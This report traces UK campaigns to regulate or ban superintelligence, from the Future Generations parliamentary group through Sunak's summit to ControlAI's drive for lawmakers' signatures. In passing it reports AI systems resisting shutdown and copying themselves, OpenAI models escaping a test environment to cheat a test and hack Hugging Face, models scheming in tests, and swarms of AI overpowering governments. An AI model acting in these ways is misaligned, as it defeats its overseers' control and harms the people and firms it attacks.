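# UK parliamentarians and the campaigns on extinction risk from AI

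## What the campaigns ask for and what a member of Parliament can do about it

Since late 2024, campaigners in the United Kingdom have pressed legislators to treat superintelligence, a hypothetical AI system that surpasses humans at most or all cognitive tasks, as a threat to national security and human survival. By July 2026, more than 125 UK lawmakers supported the campaign of ControlAI, a non-profit, according to Fortune (2026). They included MPs, peers and members of the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. In September, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on building superintelligence in the UK, but the government refused, as Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*. That month the UK still had no general law on AI or specific law on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models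 at a given time). The AI bill that lawyers had expected since 2024 had not appeared, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. At the end of November, Burnham announced a Cabinet committee on AI and a push for an international agreement in 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

The campaigns have gathered many signatures without getting a statute, but this is not plainly a failure, because signatures do not usually lead to statutes. Members of Parliament can act on a cause like this one in several ways, which differ greatly in how much they burden the member and in what they oblige a government to do.

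### The extinction argument

Campaigners and sympathetic members word the argument differently, but it usually moves from capability to loss of control, and then to competition.

AI companies keep building more capable general systems, and ControlAI warns that superintelligence, which it defines as AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation, could arrive before 2030. Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who later introduced the bill to ban it, argued in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that nobody will control such a system if developers build it with anything like today's methods. He said it will resist shutdown, improve itself and copy itself. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a reason to expect this when he endorsed the campaign: developers do not understand what they are building. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk.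 We must ban it*, ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, described how losing control could lead to extinction. He pictures swarms of autonomous systems that outcompete humanity and overpower governments.

Competition explains why nobody stops. Sobel accuses the companies of racing recklessly, and each might justify continuing by pointing at the others. He replies that a superintelligence would be a threat actor in its own right, as dangerous to the country that built it as to anyone else. If he is right about control, there is nothing to gain from winning the race, and a British ban could not by itself protect Britain. This is why the campaigns pair domestic law with a demand for an international agreement.

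The argument depends mostly on the claim about control. Sobel's main evidence is an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's systems escaped their test environment during a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. This is good evidence that a leading developer failed to contain models it already had. It is weaker evidence that a system would turn on humanity in general, because by Sobel's account these models were looking for a way to cheat on a test. The case for acting does not need certainty, though. Evan Hubinger, who works on keeping Anthropic's models aligned with their users' interests, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10% in a post that Mondaq quotes, and a legislator might reasonably think that is enough to justify acting.

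Members who make this argument cite two public statements. One is a single sentence published on 30 May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Its signatories ranked reducing the risk of extinction from AI as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman and Hassabis matter most in Parliament, because they let a member with no technical background cite the people building the technology. The sentence contains no policy. Its signatories ranked priorities and did not compare probabilities, so ControlAI's slogan that experts see an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war" is a little stronger than what they signed.

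The other statement, launched on 22 October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, another American non-profit, does propose a policy. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that the work can proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. More than 50,000 people, including five Nobel laureates, had signed by the time the Center for AI Safety published *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, as a signatory. The Decoder's *The AI pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* notes that the institute's early 2023 letter, which called for a six-month pause on advanced AI research, had no effect on the industry's pace.

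### ControlAI and PauseAI UK

ControlAI is one of two organisations that have brought these ideas to Parliament. Miotti is its founder and chief executive, and Fortune describes Luciana Berger, a former Labour MP who now sits in the House of Lords, as leading its campaign for official recognition of the threat. The organisation works through private briefings. It says its systematic work with UK lawmakers began in November 2024 and claims to have briefed more than 150 parliamentarians and the Prime Minister's office. It also advises members on amendments, offers them its own draft bill, and gives the public a tool for writing to their MPs.

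PauseAI UK, which began as a street movement, is the British chapter of PauseAI, a network that says it held protests in thirteen countries in May 2024. Joseph Miller directs the chapter, and Matilda da Rui is his deputy. Until the middle of 2025 one organiser largely ran it alone, and its biggest protest had drawn fewer than 50 people. In February 2026 it co-organised a march of about 300 people through King's Cross in London. These figures come from *One year of PauseAI UK*, the group's own review, which puts its costs at about £100,000 a year and its guaranteed funding at no more than a few months. The chapter also lobbies Parliament. It wrote an open letter about Google DeepMind that more than 60 politicians signed. It also proposed a debate on AI safety in Westminster Hall, the Commons' second debating chamber, sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. That is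 a lot of access for such a small organisation, though drafting speeches does not show that it changed any MP's mind.

The two groups want different things, and the differences are easy to lose because the same members often support both.

The mildest demand is for binding regulation, which would let companies keep developing AI under legal duties that the state can enforce. PauseAI UK proposes a worldwide pause on the development of more powerful systems until an international agency judges that it can continue safely. The group thinks governments could enforce a pause because so few firms make the necessary chips. ControlAI wants to prohibit superintelligence but allow other AI development to continue.

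Miotti says that slowing down does nothing about the extinction threat. He was answering the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who had called for "pacing" AI. His objection has less force against PauseAI, whose pause would also last until the danger had passed. The October 2025 call is for a prohibition that could be lifted once certain conditions were met, so it is hard to distinguish from a pause on superintelligence alone. A pause and a ban differ mainly in how much AI development they stop. A pause would stop work on systems that nobody would call superintelligent, while a ban is narrower but requires someone to decide in advance which unbuilt systems would count.

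ControlAI asks UK legislators to sign a statement that is milder than its own policy. Supporters of the *Campaign Statement* declare that superintelligence would compromise national and global security, and they ask the government to keep its promise of binding regulation on the most powerful AI, but not to impose a ban. The statement mentions extinction only as something scientists and company heads have warned about. On policy, a Labour MP who signs is asking a Labour government to do what it had already said it would do.

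### What each instrument costs and what it can force

Signing such a statement takes only an email, though appearing on a campaign website might be embarrassing. The government need not respond. The formal equivalent in Parliament is the early day motion, a short text that MPs sign to put a view on record and that the Commons hardly ever debates. One MP complained to the Commons in 2012 that these motions have no legislative effect and rarely any influence, according to Parallel Parliament's *Monday 6th February 2012* (2012). The number of signatures does not affect whether a motion is debated, according to UK Parliament's *What are Early day motions?*, and in an average session some seventy or eighty motions attract more than a hundred. All of those signatures come from MPs, whereas fewer than half the names on ControlAI's list do, so its total is respectable by Westminster standards but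 not astonishing.

An open letter has no more formal force, but signing one can be riskier for an MP's career. A government backbencher who publicly asks the Prime Minister to change course is disagreeing with the person who appoints ministers. Signatories can hope for a public reply, which may be a refusal.

Questions oblige a minister to speak. In the Lords, members enter a ballot four weeks ahead for one of at most four oral questions a day. Each member may table up to seven a year, plus a separate allowance of topical questions. Each question gets ten minutes. Under the rules in UK Parliament's *Statements, questions and motions*, the minister's first answer should not exceed 75 words, and other members then ask short supplementary questions. The original question may not contain opinion or argument, so a peer cannot use it to make the case that AI poses an extinction risk, only to ask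 what the government has assessed or intends to do. A competent minister can answer without committing to anything.

A question for short debate allows more time, either an hour or an hour and a half. A peer may ask only one in a calendar year and again depends on a ballot. The questioner has ten minutes, the minister has twelve to reply, and the other speakers share the rest. There is no vote, and the questioner has no right to answer the minister. The debate puts the government's position on the record at some length, and members can quote it later.

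Only a change to the law can bind companies, and the quickest route is usually to amend a bill that ministers already want to pass, because they have found parliamentary time for it. A government with a Commons majority can normally defeat an amendment it dislikes, but when members debate one, a minister has to explain why the government accepts or resists it. The sponsor can then press for a vote or withdraw the amendment in return for an assurance. An amendment must fit the subject of the bill, and there was no AI bill to amend, so ControlAI and PauseAI UK both turned to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI advised on a proposed emergency power to shut down data centres. PauseAI UK wanted the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, to receive reports of cyberattacks that use AI in new ways.

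An MP who wants to propose a law can introduce a private member's bill, for example under the Ten Minute Rule. The party whips, who manage each party's members and their votes, allot the slots. The MP speaks for ten minutes in the Commons on a Tuesday or Wednesday, straight after question time, when the chamber is relatively full, and one opponent may speak for as long. If the House agrees, the bill joins a queue for debate on a Friday. The sponsor does not need a full text at that stage, but Hansard Society's *What is a Ten Minute Rule Bill?* (2022) notes that a bill still unprinted at second reading, the first debate on its principle, can go no further.

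The session figures in Hansard Society's *Private Members' Bills (PMBs)* add up to 806 Ten Minute Rule bills from 2010 to 2024, of which five became law. Speeches on these bills have no time limit, so an opponent can talk until time runs out, and supporters need 100 MPs in the chamber on a Friday to force a decision. If the bill requires new public spending, only the government can move the resolution that allows it. Institute for Government's *Private members' bills* describes these obstacles, and also a blocked bill that still led to a new law. In 2018 a single MP's objection stopped a bill against upskirting, and the government then brought in its own legislation. Ruth Dixon of Oxford and Anne-Marie Griffiths of the Commons' Public Bill Office distinguish "functional" bills, which members mean to turn into law, from "expressive" ones, and find that Westminster's procedures lean towards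 the expressive kind (Dixon and Griffiths, 2024). It would therefore be a mistake to judge a Ten Minute Rule bill on superintelligence mainly by whether it passes.

A select committee report takes the most work. Backbenchers from several parties gather evidence over months and have to agree on recommendations, so no member can produce one alone. By convention the government publishes a reply, normally within two months, but it can reject everything in the report. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, which has members from both Houses, called for an AI bill in a report in September 2026.

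### Who is free to act, and what a signature is worth

Ministers can use almost none of these instruments against their own government, because collective responsibility requires them to defend its policy in public or resign. Ministers, whips and MPs who serve as ministers' aides do not normally sign early day motions, and when an MP becomes a minister, officials remove their name from any motion they have already signed. Backbenchers have no such duty, though they face pressure from their party whips and perhaps hope for promotion. Peers are freer still because they have no seat to lose, and UK Parliament describes many of them as appointees chosen for their knowledge and experience. Former ministers combine this freedom with some authority, and 15 of them signed the September letter to Burnham. Their support is weak evidence of what serving ministers think, since serving ministers could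 not have signed even if they agreed.

A vote would be better evidence of commitment than any of these lists. Campaigners choose the wording of a statement and approach the people most likely to agree, and nobody counts those who declined. In a vote, members must take a position on a particular legal text, often against pressure from the whips, and opponents go on the record too. But private members' bills seldom get that far, and only one faced a vote at second reading in the 2019–24 parliament. Most supporters of these campaigns may never face such a vote, so the best available substitute is to look at which scarce parliamentary opportunities they have used on the issue. A peer who uses their only question for short debate of the year on superintelligence cannot raise anything else that way until January, and an MP who uses a Ten Minute Rule slot on it takes one of the few available to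 their party.

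## How extinction risk entered British politics between 2017 and 2024

Rishi Sunak, the Conservative Prime Minister from October 2022 to July 2024, took up extinction risk from AI although hardly any backbencher had pressed him to. In May 2023 he and the heads of three AI companies issued a joint statement that mentioned "existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. By November he had hosted an international summit on AI safety and founded a state institute to test AI models. ControlAI had not yet begun its work with lawmakers. Cambridge students had started a parliamentary group on existential risk in 2017, but it had spent most of its time on other subjects.

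### A parliamentary group for people not yet born

MPs and peers who share an interest can form an all-party parliamentary group. mySociety's *What happened to all the APPGs?* (2024) mentions groups for jazz, craft and Parkrun. Parliament registers these groups but gives them no powers or budget, so a charity, membership body or consultancy usually provides the staff.

The All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations grew out of research by Natalie Jones, Mark O'Brien and Thomas Ryan, members of a Cambridge student society. They studied how different countries represent the interests of people not yet born, and settled on a parliamentary group as the model that suited Britain. According to *A little bit of funding goes a long way* (Sam Hilton, 2021), Jones and another student, Tildy Stokes, founded the group in the autumn of 2017. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER),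 a research centre at the University of Cambridge, hosted its secretariat. When it announced the group, CSER (2017) hoped for more productive discussion of future generations, "and hence existential risk". Because the group put future generations first, an MP who worried about the climate or short-sighted budgets could easily join without having any opinion on extinction.

Lord (Martin) Rees, then the Astronomer Royal, gave the students credibility in Parliament. He had co-founded CSER and sat in the Lords, so he could speak both for the research centre and as a parliamentarian. He became one of the group's first officers, alongside the Labour MPs Daniel Zeichner (the chair) and Bambos Charalambous and the Conservative MP Cheryl Gillan. The group had eighteen members when it launched in Parliament on 22 January 2018. Rees called future generations "the ultimate unrepresented constituency",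 according to CSER's *Cambridge students join forces with MPs to launch APPG* (2018). *New APPG launched to fight for Future Generations* (Hanton, 2018) reports that he named three sources of technological risk: biology, cyber and artificial intelligence. AI had also come up at the group's inaugural meeting a few months earlier, when Simon Beard, a CSER researcher, told members that the technology's true potential might remain unknown for many years, but that this was the easiest time to influence its development.

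Students and volunteers ran the group until March 2019, when Hilton and Caroline Baylon took over as paid staff. Hilton had worked in the civil service and in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many people in that movement prioritise preventing human extinction. Baylon came from defence and think tanks. The group's membership rose from 23 to 108 by June 2021. All the members sat at Westminster, unlike some of ControlAI's later supporters. Joining did not commit them to any view about AI.

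The *APPG for Future Generations Impact report* (Brian and Hilton, 2021) puts the cost of thirteen months' work by the All-Party Parliamentary Group (APPG) for Future Generations at £63,500, which paid for fewer than two full-time staff. Most of the money came from funders concerned with humanity's long-term survival. By June 2022 the group had received more than $250,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and more than $60,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, according to the EA Forum's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations*.

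Its clearest success was a House of Lords committee to hold a one-year inquiry into how the country assesses and plans for risks. Rees called for the inquiry with the group's support, and the Lords agreed to it in 2020. In March 2021, after Hilton and Baylon had written a paper on risk assessment, the government promised to review its own approach. Brian and Hilton claimed most of the credit for that promise, citing a letter of thanks from the Deputy National Security Adviser. But they admitted there was a decent chance it would have happened anyway, because officials had agreed so easily that they may already have been planning it.

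Hilton reviewed these claims in December 2025, in *APPG for Future Generations past impact review*. He found that the government had made incremental changes to how it handles extreme risks, though he noted that much of this work is not public. In 2021 he and Brian had been almost sure that the group had caused the Scottish government to plan a commissioner for future generations. Four years later Scotland still had no commissioner, and he thought it somewhat unlikely to get one. The group had also campaigned for a Wellbeing of Future Generations Bill, which Lord Bird introduced in the Lords and the Conservative MP Simon Fell took up in the Commons. It did not become law. Hilton concluded that a government commitment does not by itself change policy, and that somebody has to keep checking whether officials carry it out.

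Very little of this concerned AI. Hilton was mainly interested in long-term decision-making, national risk management and pandemics. Baylon, who took over most of the work in 2022, turned towards defence and Ukraine. Founders Pledge's *All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations* lists the risks of large language models among the subjects the group hoped to explore if it had more money. Hilton came to think that more work on specific risks might have achieved more. The group helped to make long-term and catastrophic risk a respectable subject in Parliament, but it would be hard to show that it influenced any minister on AI.

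Early in 2024 Baylon went to the United States because of a family emergency, and there was no money for a replacement. The future generations group came off the register that March. At the end of that month Parliament tightened its rules for such groups, requiring at least 20 members and more financial reporting, and the number of registered groups fell from 722 to 444. But the future generations group once had five times the required membership, and Hilton attributes its disappearance to the lack of staff. It registered again in November 2025.

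### Sunak and the company heads

The government's first full statement of AI policy was a white paper published in March 2023. In it, ministers proposed to leave AI to existing regulators, guided by common principles, and not to legislate for the time being. Politico later pointed out that they had dealt with existential risk in four words, "high impact, low probability".

The mood changed quickly that spring. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 and a much stronger model, GPT-4, in March 2023. In early May, Geoffrey Hinton left Google and began warning publicly about the technology he had helped create. On 24 May, Sunak met the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. They discussed risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats", according to the joint statement in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading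 CEOs in AI* (2023). They also discussed safety measures that the companies might adopt voluntarily. Sunak defended the white paper's approach as deliberately agile and promised no new law.

The statement does not make clear who brought up existential threats, but it was a joint text, so both sides had presumably accepted the phrase. Six days later, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk. In June, Sunak announced his plan for a summit. Policymakers were by then "in a state of panic", according to ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.'s AI Summit* (2023), and few had begun to work out a response. The company heads may have persuaded Sunak, but the order of events fits equally well with him reading the same alarming news as everyone else and seeing a chance for Britain to lead on something.

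At the May meeting the chief executives had also agreed to work with the Foundation Model Taskforce, a new government unit with an initial £100 million, more than 1,500 times what the future generations group spent in its thirteen months. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair it. He had argued in a *Financial Times* essay in April, headlined "We must slow down the race to God-like AI", that the leading companies were taking reckless risks. As chair, he recruited AI researchers into government so that officials could examine the models for themselves. In September the unit became the Frontier AI Taskforce.

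### Bletchley Park and the AI Safety Institute

Sunak gave his fullest account of the danger on 26 October, a week before the summit, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (Sunak, 2023). He told an audience at the Royal Society that he was "unashamedly optimistic" about technology, then quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence and warned that in the most unlikely and extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI altogether. But he added that people did not need to lose sleep over this, and that some experts thought it would never happen.

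Sunak concluded from this that the companies should not be the only ones to test their own products, so Britain would set up an AI Safety Institute. He also concluded that the government should not rush to regulate but find out more first, because it could not write sensible laws for something it did not yet understand. Campaigners now use much the same premise to argue for a prohibition.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration. They recognised that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberately or not, and named problems of control among the possible causes. They did not mention extinction or take on any binding duties. Getting the United States and China to agree to the same text about losing control of AI was still a diplomatic achievement.

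On the second day, several governments and leading companies agreed to work together on testing new models before release. This agreement was again voluntary. In *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit*, Sunak (2023) presented the meeting as a way to seize AI's opportunities while giving people "peace of mind".

The AI Safety Institute took over the taskforce's staff and work, and Hogarth remained chair. UK Parliament's *AI large language models have started a global discussion about the future* (2024) puts its government funding at £400 million to the end of the decade. The institute could test models and publish its findings, but it had no legal power to demand access or stop a release. It outlasted Sunak's government and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Sunak created it without an Act of Parliament, and it has had more practical effect than anything else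 that came out of 2023.

### The charge of capture

Critics soon offered an explanation for Sunak's change of mind. In September 2023 Politico reported that people associated with effective altruism, whom it described as a chorus of AI Cassandras, had helped to bring it about. It contrasted the four words in the white paper with the summit, the taskforce and the Prime Minister's references to existential risk, all of which followed within six months. spiked's *Why are the elites suddenly so terrified about AI?* (2023), an opinion piece from December, was much blunter, declaring that "the weirdos have captured Westminster". It attributed their respectability to the money of Silicon Valley billionaires, among them Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted cryptocurrency fraudster.

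There is good evidence for the milder claim. Funders close to effective altruism did pay for the future generations group, and people in these circles claimed influence well before critics alleged it. In 2021 a member of CSER commented under Brian and Hilton's report that the UK had developed a "very successful and effective policy engagement network", and that this network had probably played a significant role in the government's interest in catastrophic and existential risks. People tend to overrate their friends' work, but it would be odd to dismiss Politico's story as a conspiracy theory when someone at one of the network's own research centres had proudly said much the same.

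Capture, however, would mean more than influence. It would mean that ministers had stopped weighing other advice, and their policy suggests they had not. Sunak kept to the white paper's refusal to legislate and described extinction as an unlikely extreme. A paper that the government published before the summit reported that many experts thought an existential threat very improbable, though it did not rule one out. Effective altruists may have obtained a summit and an institute from the government, but they obtained no legal limit on any developer. Some of the most prominent people giving the warning, such as Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, also owed their authority to decades of research on neural networks and not to the movement. Nor does a billionaire's funding of a claim about AI make the claim false.

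Another worry is regulatory capture, in which an industry gains so much sway over the officials who oversee it that they serve its interests. A large AI developer might welcome talk of catastrophe if it led to licences that only large developers could afford, or if it drew attention away from copyright and competition. Sunak could answer that he had set up a state testing institute so that companies would not be left to judge the safety of their own models. That answer is only partly convincing, because the institute's staff depended on the companies' goodwill to decide which models they could see, and when.

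### What the two committees concluded

Neither parliamentary committee that examined AI policy in these years adopted the extinction argument, but both called for more legislation than Sunak was willing to introduce.

The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, chaired by the Conservative MP Greg Clark, reported first, publishing *The governance of artificial intelligence: interim report* on 31 August 2023. The committee listed twelve challenges for AI governance, including bias, privacy, copyright and employment, and placed the existential challenge last. It noted that some people regard AI as a major threat to human life, and said that if this is a possibility, governance has to protect national security. It did not try to judge how likely the threat was. Its most pressing recommendation was a tightly focused AI bill in the next King's Speech, in which the government sets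 out its planned laws for the coming session, because it feared that the European Union and the United States would otherwise set the standards. The King's Speech on 7 November, five days after the summit closed, included no such bill.

The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee took evidence from 41 expert witnesses and published *Large language models and generative AI* in February 2024. The committee called concerns about existential risk "exaggerated" and warned that they must not distract policymakers from more immediate priorities. It thought it "almost certain" that such risks would not materialise within three years, and highly likely that they would not within ten, according to IBTimes UK's *House of Lords Report Urges UK Government to Reevaluate AI Safety Focus*. The committee also thought the government had moved too far towards a narrow idea of AI safety and was neglecting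 both commercial opportunity and nearer dangers such as cybercrime, terrorism, child abuse material and disinformation. Its chair, the Conservative peer Baroness Stowell, said that Britain must not miss opportunities out of caution about "far-off and improbable risks", according to the technology news site DIGIT.

The committee's expert witnesses did not all agree about this. One professor told the peers that large language models posed a limited risk and did not warrant a national response on the scale of those to nuclear proliferation or climate change, according to a UK Parliament transcript. Stuart Russell, who later endorsed ControlAI's campaign, spoke next.

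The committee had better support for its three-year forecast than for its ten-year one, because it had set out to examine where large language models were likely to go over the next three years. It was also less reassuring about catastrophic risk, which it defined as more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage. It considered this unlikely within three years but would not rule it out, and it found that nobody had agreed on any warning signs. The lack of agreed warning signs for a catastrophe on this scale might be a reason to be less confident about a larger one. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, made a similar objection when the Lords debated the report on 21 November 2024, pointing out that the committee had itself conceded a "non-zero likelihood" of existential risk (Strasburger, 2024, *Large Language Models and Generative AI*).

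The committee went further on regulation than the Prime Minister who had quoted the extinction statement at the Royal Society. The peers dismissed extinction risk, but they thought smaller risks justified mandatory safety tests for high-risk, high-impact models, and that it was naïve to rely on voluntary promises from a few firms. They also considered regulatory capture a "real and growing" danger and asked for stronger safeguards against it in the technology department and the new institute. Belief in extinction risk and support for binding law therefore did not go together in these years.

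The government published its reply on 2 May 2024, three months after the report and a month later than normal. Sunak called a general election less than three weeks afterwards.

### Labour's promise

Labour had already moved towards compulsory rules. Two days after the Lords report, Peter Kyle, then the party's technology spokesman, said that a Labour government would legally require AI companies to share their safety test results. In its election manifesto, *Change*, published on 13 June 2024, the party broadened this into a promise to "ensure the safe development and use of AI models" by introducing "binding regulation on ...". In the same sentence, it promised to ban the creation of sexually explicit deepfakes.

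The pledge is in the manifesto's chapter on economic growth and does not mention extinction, superintelligence or loss of control. Labour did not specify which duties it would impose, who would enforce them or how powerful a model would have to be for them to apply. Either a modest law on sharing test results or a licensing system with the power to refuse permission could have satisfied the wording. But the pledge did commit the party to binding rules for a few companies at the frontier. Labour won the election on 4 July, and more than two years later its government had still not introduced the bill.

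## ControlAI's statement and how its signatures were gathered

ControlAI built its British campaign on Labour's unkept promise on AI regulation. Its four-sentence statement for legislators ends by claiming that the UK can secure the benefits of AI and limit the risks by "delivering on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". By 5 May 2026, 125 legislators had signed it. That is a lot for an organisation with about three people working on the UK and, by its own account, no contacts in Parliament when it started. But nearly every figure about the campaign comes from ControlAI or its allies, and some are less significant than they seem.

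### What a signatory agrees to

The first sentence reports other people's warnings about extinction without endorsing them, so a member could sign it while privately thinking the scientists were wrong. The next sentence praises specialised AI for its benefits to growth, innovation and public services, so members can sign without looking opposed to technology. The strongest claim that signatories make in their own voice comes next: "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." This claim uses "would" rather than "could" and makes no exception for carefully built systems.

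Anyone who took that sentence literally would struggle to explain why a government should permit superintelligence at all. But the statement then calls only for binding regulation, defined as loosely as in Labour's manifesto, and signatories do not promise to vote for any particular bill.

ControlAI tends to describe its supporters as having agreed to a little more than this. When Lord Robathan signed in November 2025, ControlAI (2025) announced that he was "acknowledging the extinction threat posed by AI". Journalists have confused ControlAI's statement with the Center for AI Safety's earlier one. The Epoch Times' *More than 100 UK lawmakers back call for regulations on advanced AI* carries a correction because it originally listed Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio as backers of ControlAI's campaign.

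ControlAI's Canadian statement asks for more than its British one. Its supporters call for an international "trust but verify" regime to prohibit superintelligence, and ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* claims more than 30 Canadian lawmakers as supporters. ControlAI can therefore ask legislators for a ban directly, but in Britain it started with a milder request. A critic might say this was a way to win members over before asking them to back a ban. However, ControlAI is open about wanting a prohibition, and a member who looked it up before signing would have quickly found that out. The 125 British signatures should not be counted as support for a ban.

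### From a cold email to a public name

In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (May 2025), García Martínez, who leads ControlAI's contact with UK parliamentarians, described how the work began. At first she looked for members with a known interest in AI, but this was slow, so she started writing to members who had shown none. More of them replied than she expected. She kept writing to those who did not reply, and she says that nobody was angry and some thanked her. She tried to end each meeting by asking which colleague might also be interested.

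A briefing lasts about 45 minutes, usually with two people from ControlAI. García Martínez estimated that 80–85% of the parliamentarians she met were only somewhat familiar with AI and mostly used chatbots for simple tasks. One staffer told her that ChatGPT was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" MPs typically have three to five staff, who are busy with constituency work, and some peers have none, so a free explanation was useful to them. Several parliamentarians said they were used to hearing from technology companies about AI's benefits.

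García Martínez opens by showing the member the Center for AI Safety's sentence and letting them read the list of names. She does not start by arguing that AI could kill everyone, because she thinks a policy adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to be believed. Then she explains what might be worrying the people on the list. Developers train an AI system on large amounts of data instead of writing it line by line like ordinary software, and they do not really understand how the result works. She has also used research in which frontier models schemed during tests, and she points out that engineers have to show that a bridge, a medicine or an aircraft is safe before anyone relies on it.

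Some members reply that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. She answers that Hinton left Google to speak about the risks, and that some employees were willing to give up millions of dollars in equity to do the same. This is a good answer to doubts about motives, although sincere people can still be wrong. Another parliamentarian told her that a company's board would stop any system that posed an unacceptable risk, since "that is what boards are for!" She suggests asking such people whether they think boards always prevent harm.

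During the meeting, García Martínez asks for a signature. When ControlAI first showed the statement to staffers and MPs, they warned that nobody would sign it if it contained the word "extinction". García Martínez admits that she sometimes believed them. ControlAI kept the word, and by May 2025 one in three of the lawmakers it had met had signed.

Once a member has agreed, ControlAI puts the name on its website and often announces it on social media. Lord Robathan's name appeared there on 7 November 2025, and Lord Goldsmith's, as the 90th, four days later. Publicity is the main purpose. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, says the aim was "common knowledge", meaning that legislators should understand the problem and know that their colleagues do too. A politician who worries about looking eccentric takes less risk by joining a long list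 than by signing first. She found the first few supporters the hardest to get. The list then grew from about ten names to about 40 or 50 in line with the number of briefings. After that, supporters began introducing their colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange.

ControlAI wants parliamentarians who sign its statement to take further action. One parliamentarian interrupted a briefing to complain, "I can go home very aware and still not know what to do." García Martínez has since tried to bring up the next steps earlier, such as speaking in a debate, questioning a minister or supporting an amendment. ControlAI also wants an MP to introduce its draft bill, which it prepared with parliamentary lawyers and presented to Downing Street. The actor and writer Stephen Fry has publicly urged MPs to introduce it. By early 2026 García Martínez was discussing prohibition, which the statement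 does not mention, more directly with members who had signed.

### The total, from 2025 to the summer of 2026

About 70 parliamentarians had been briefed by mid-May 2025. If one in three of them had signed, the campaign had roughly two dozen supporters at that point. ControlAI announced more than 85 supporters on 3 November and 90 on 11 November. The total had passed 100 by 9 December and 110 by the end of January 2026. By 5 May, 125 parliamentarians had signed. Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 sat in the legislatures of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland.

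The figure has hardly moved since. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) put it at more than 125 at the end of July, and ControlAI was still claiming "over 125" in late August. ControlAI had added about 60 signatures between May and November 2025, or about eleven a month, but it added only about fifteen between the end of January and early May 2026, closer to five a month. García Martínez wrote in February that the message was spreading "faster and faster", which may have been true of speeches and questions in Parliament but was not true of signatures. The members most open to the argument had probably signed by then, and ControlAI had moved on to asking for amendments and a bill, and to expanding in other countries. The total did not jump that summer even though OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, which suggests that alarming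 news is not enough to produce signatures.

García Martínez partly attributes the earlier growth to outside events, including the visible speed of AI development and sexualised deepfakes, which made some parliamentarians doubt whether existing law was adequate. Their effects are hard to separate from those of the briefings because they happened over the same months.

### Who signed

ControlAI's website lists slightly fewer supporters than the organisation claims in total. The list contains 120 different names: 44 MPs, 44 peers and 32 members of the devolved legislatures (16 Scottish, 9 Welsh and 7 Northern Irish).

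ControlAI's support is cross-party, as it says, but uneven. Going by the parties they stood for in 2024, 25 of the 44 MPs are Labour, five are from the Scottish National Party, four are Greens, four are from Plaid Cymru and three are Conservatives. The Liberal Democrats, the Alliance Party and the SDLP have one each. The list includes every Green and Plaid Cymru MP elected in 2024, but only about one in sixteen of Labour's and one in forty of the Conservatives', and none from Reform UK. MPs from small parties have no ministerial jobs to lose, and the veteran Labour rebels on the list, such as John McDonnell, do not expect to get one.

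Conservatives are more common among the peers. Those who signed include Viscount Camrose, who was Rishi Sunak's minister for AI; Lord Goldsmith, a former environment minister; and Baroness Evans, a former leader of the House of Lords. Lord Browne, a former Labour defence secretary, has also signed, as have Lord Butler, once the country's most senior civil servant, and the bishops of Oxford and Hereford. One of the MPs, Bambos Charalambous, was among the first officers of the parliamentary group for future generations in 2018, so there is at least some continuity with the Cambridge students' effort.

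Baroness Berger, who leads the campaign, is also on the list. She told Ahmed that superintelligence was an existential risk, but also that success for her would include serious investment in Britain's own AI capabilities. This suggests that she does not want all AI development to stop. The statement is broad enough for both people who want that and people who don't to support it.

### The press launch of December 2025

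ControlAI announced the list to the press when it passed 100 signatories. *More than 100 UK lawmakers call for AI regulation* (Hersey, 2025) reported the announcement on 9 December, and the Guardian also covered it. According to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*, the campaign urged Keir Starmer, then Prime Minister, to resist pressure from the United States, where the White House opposed strict rules. Andrea Miotti accused AI companies of lobbying governments to delay regulation while warning that AI might destroy humanity. He thought mandatory standards would be needed within a year or two.

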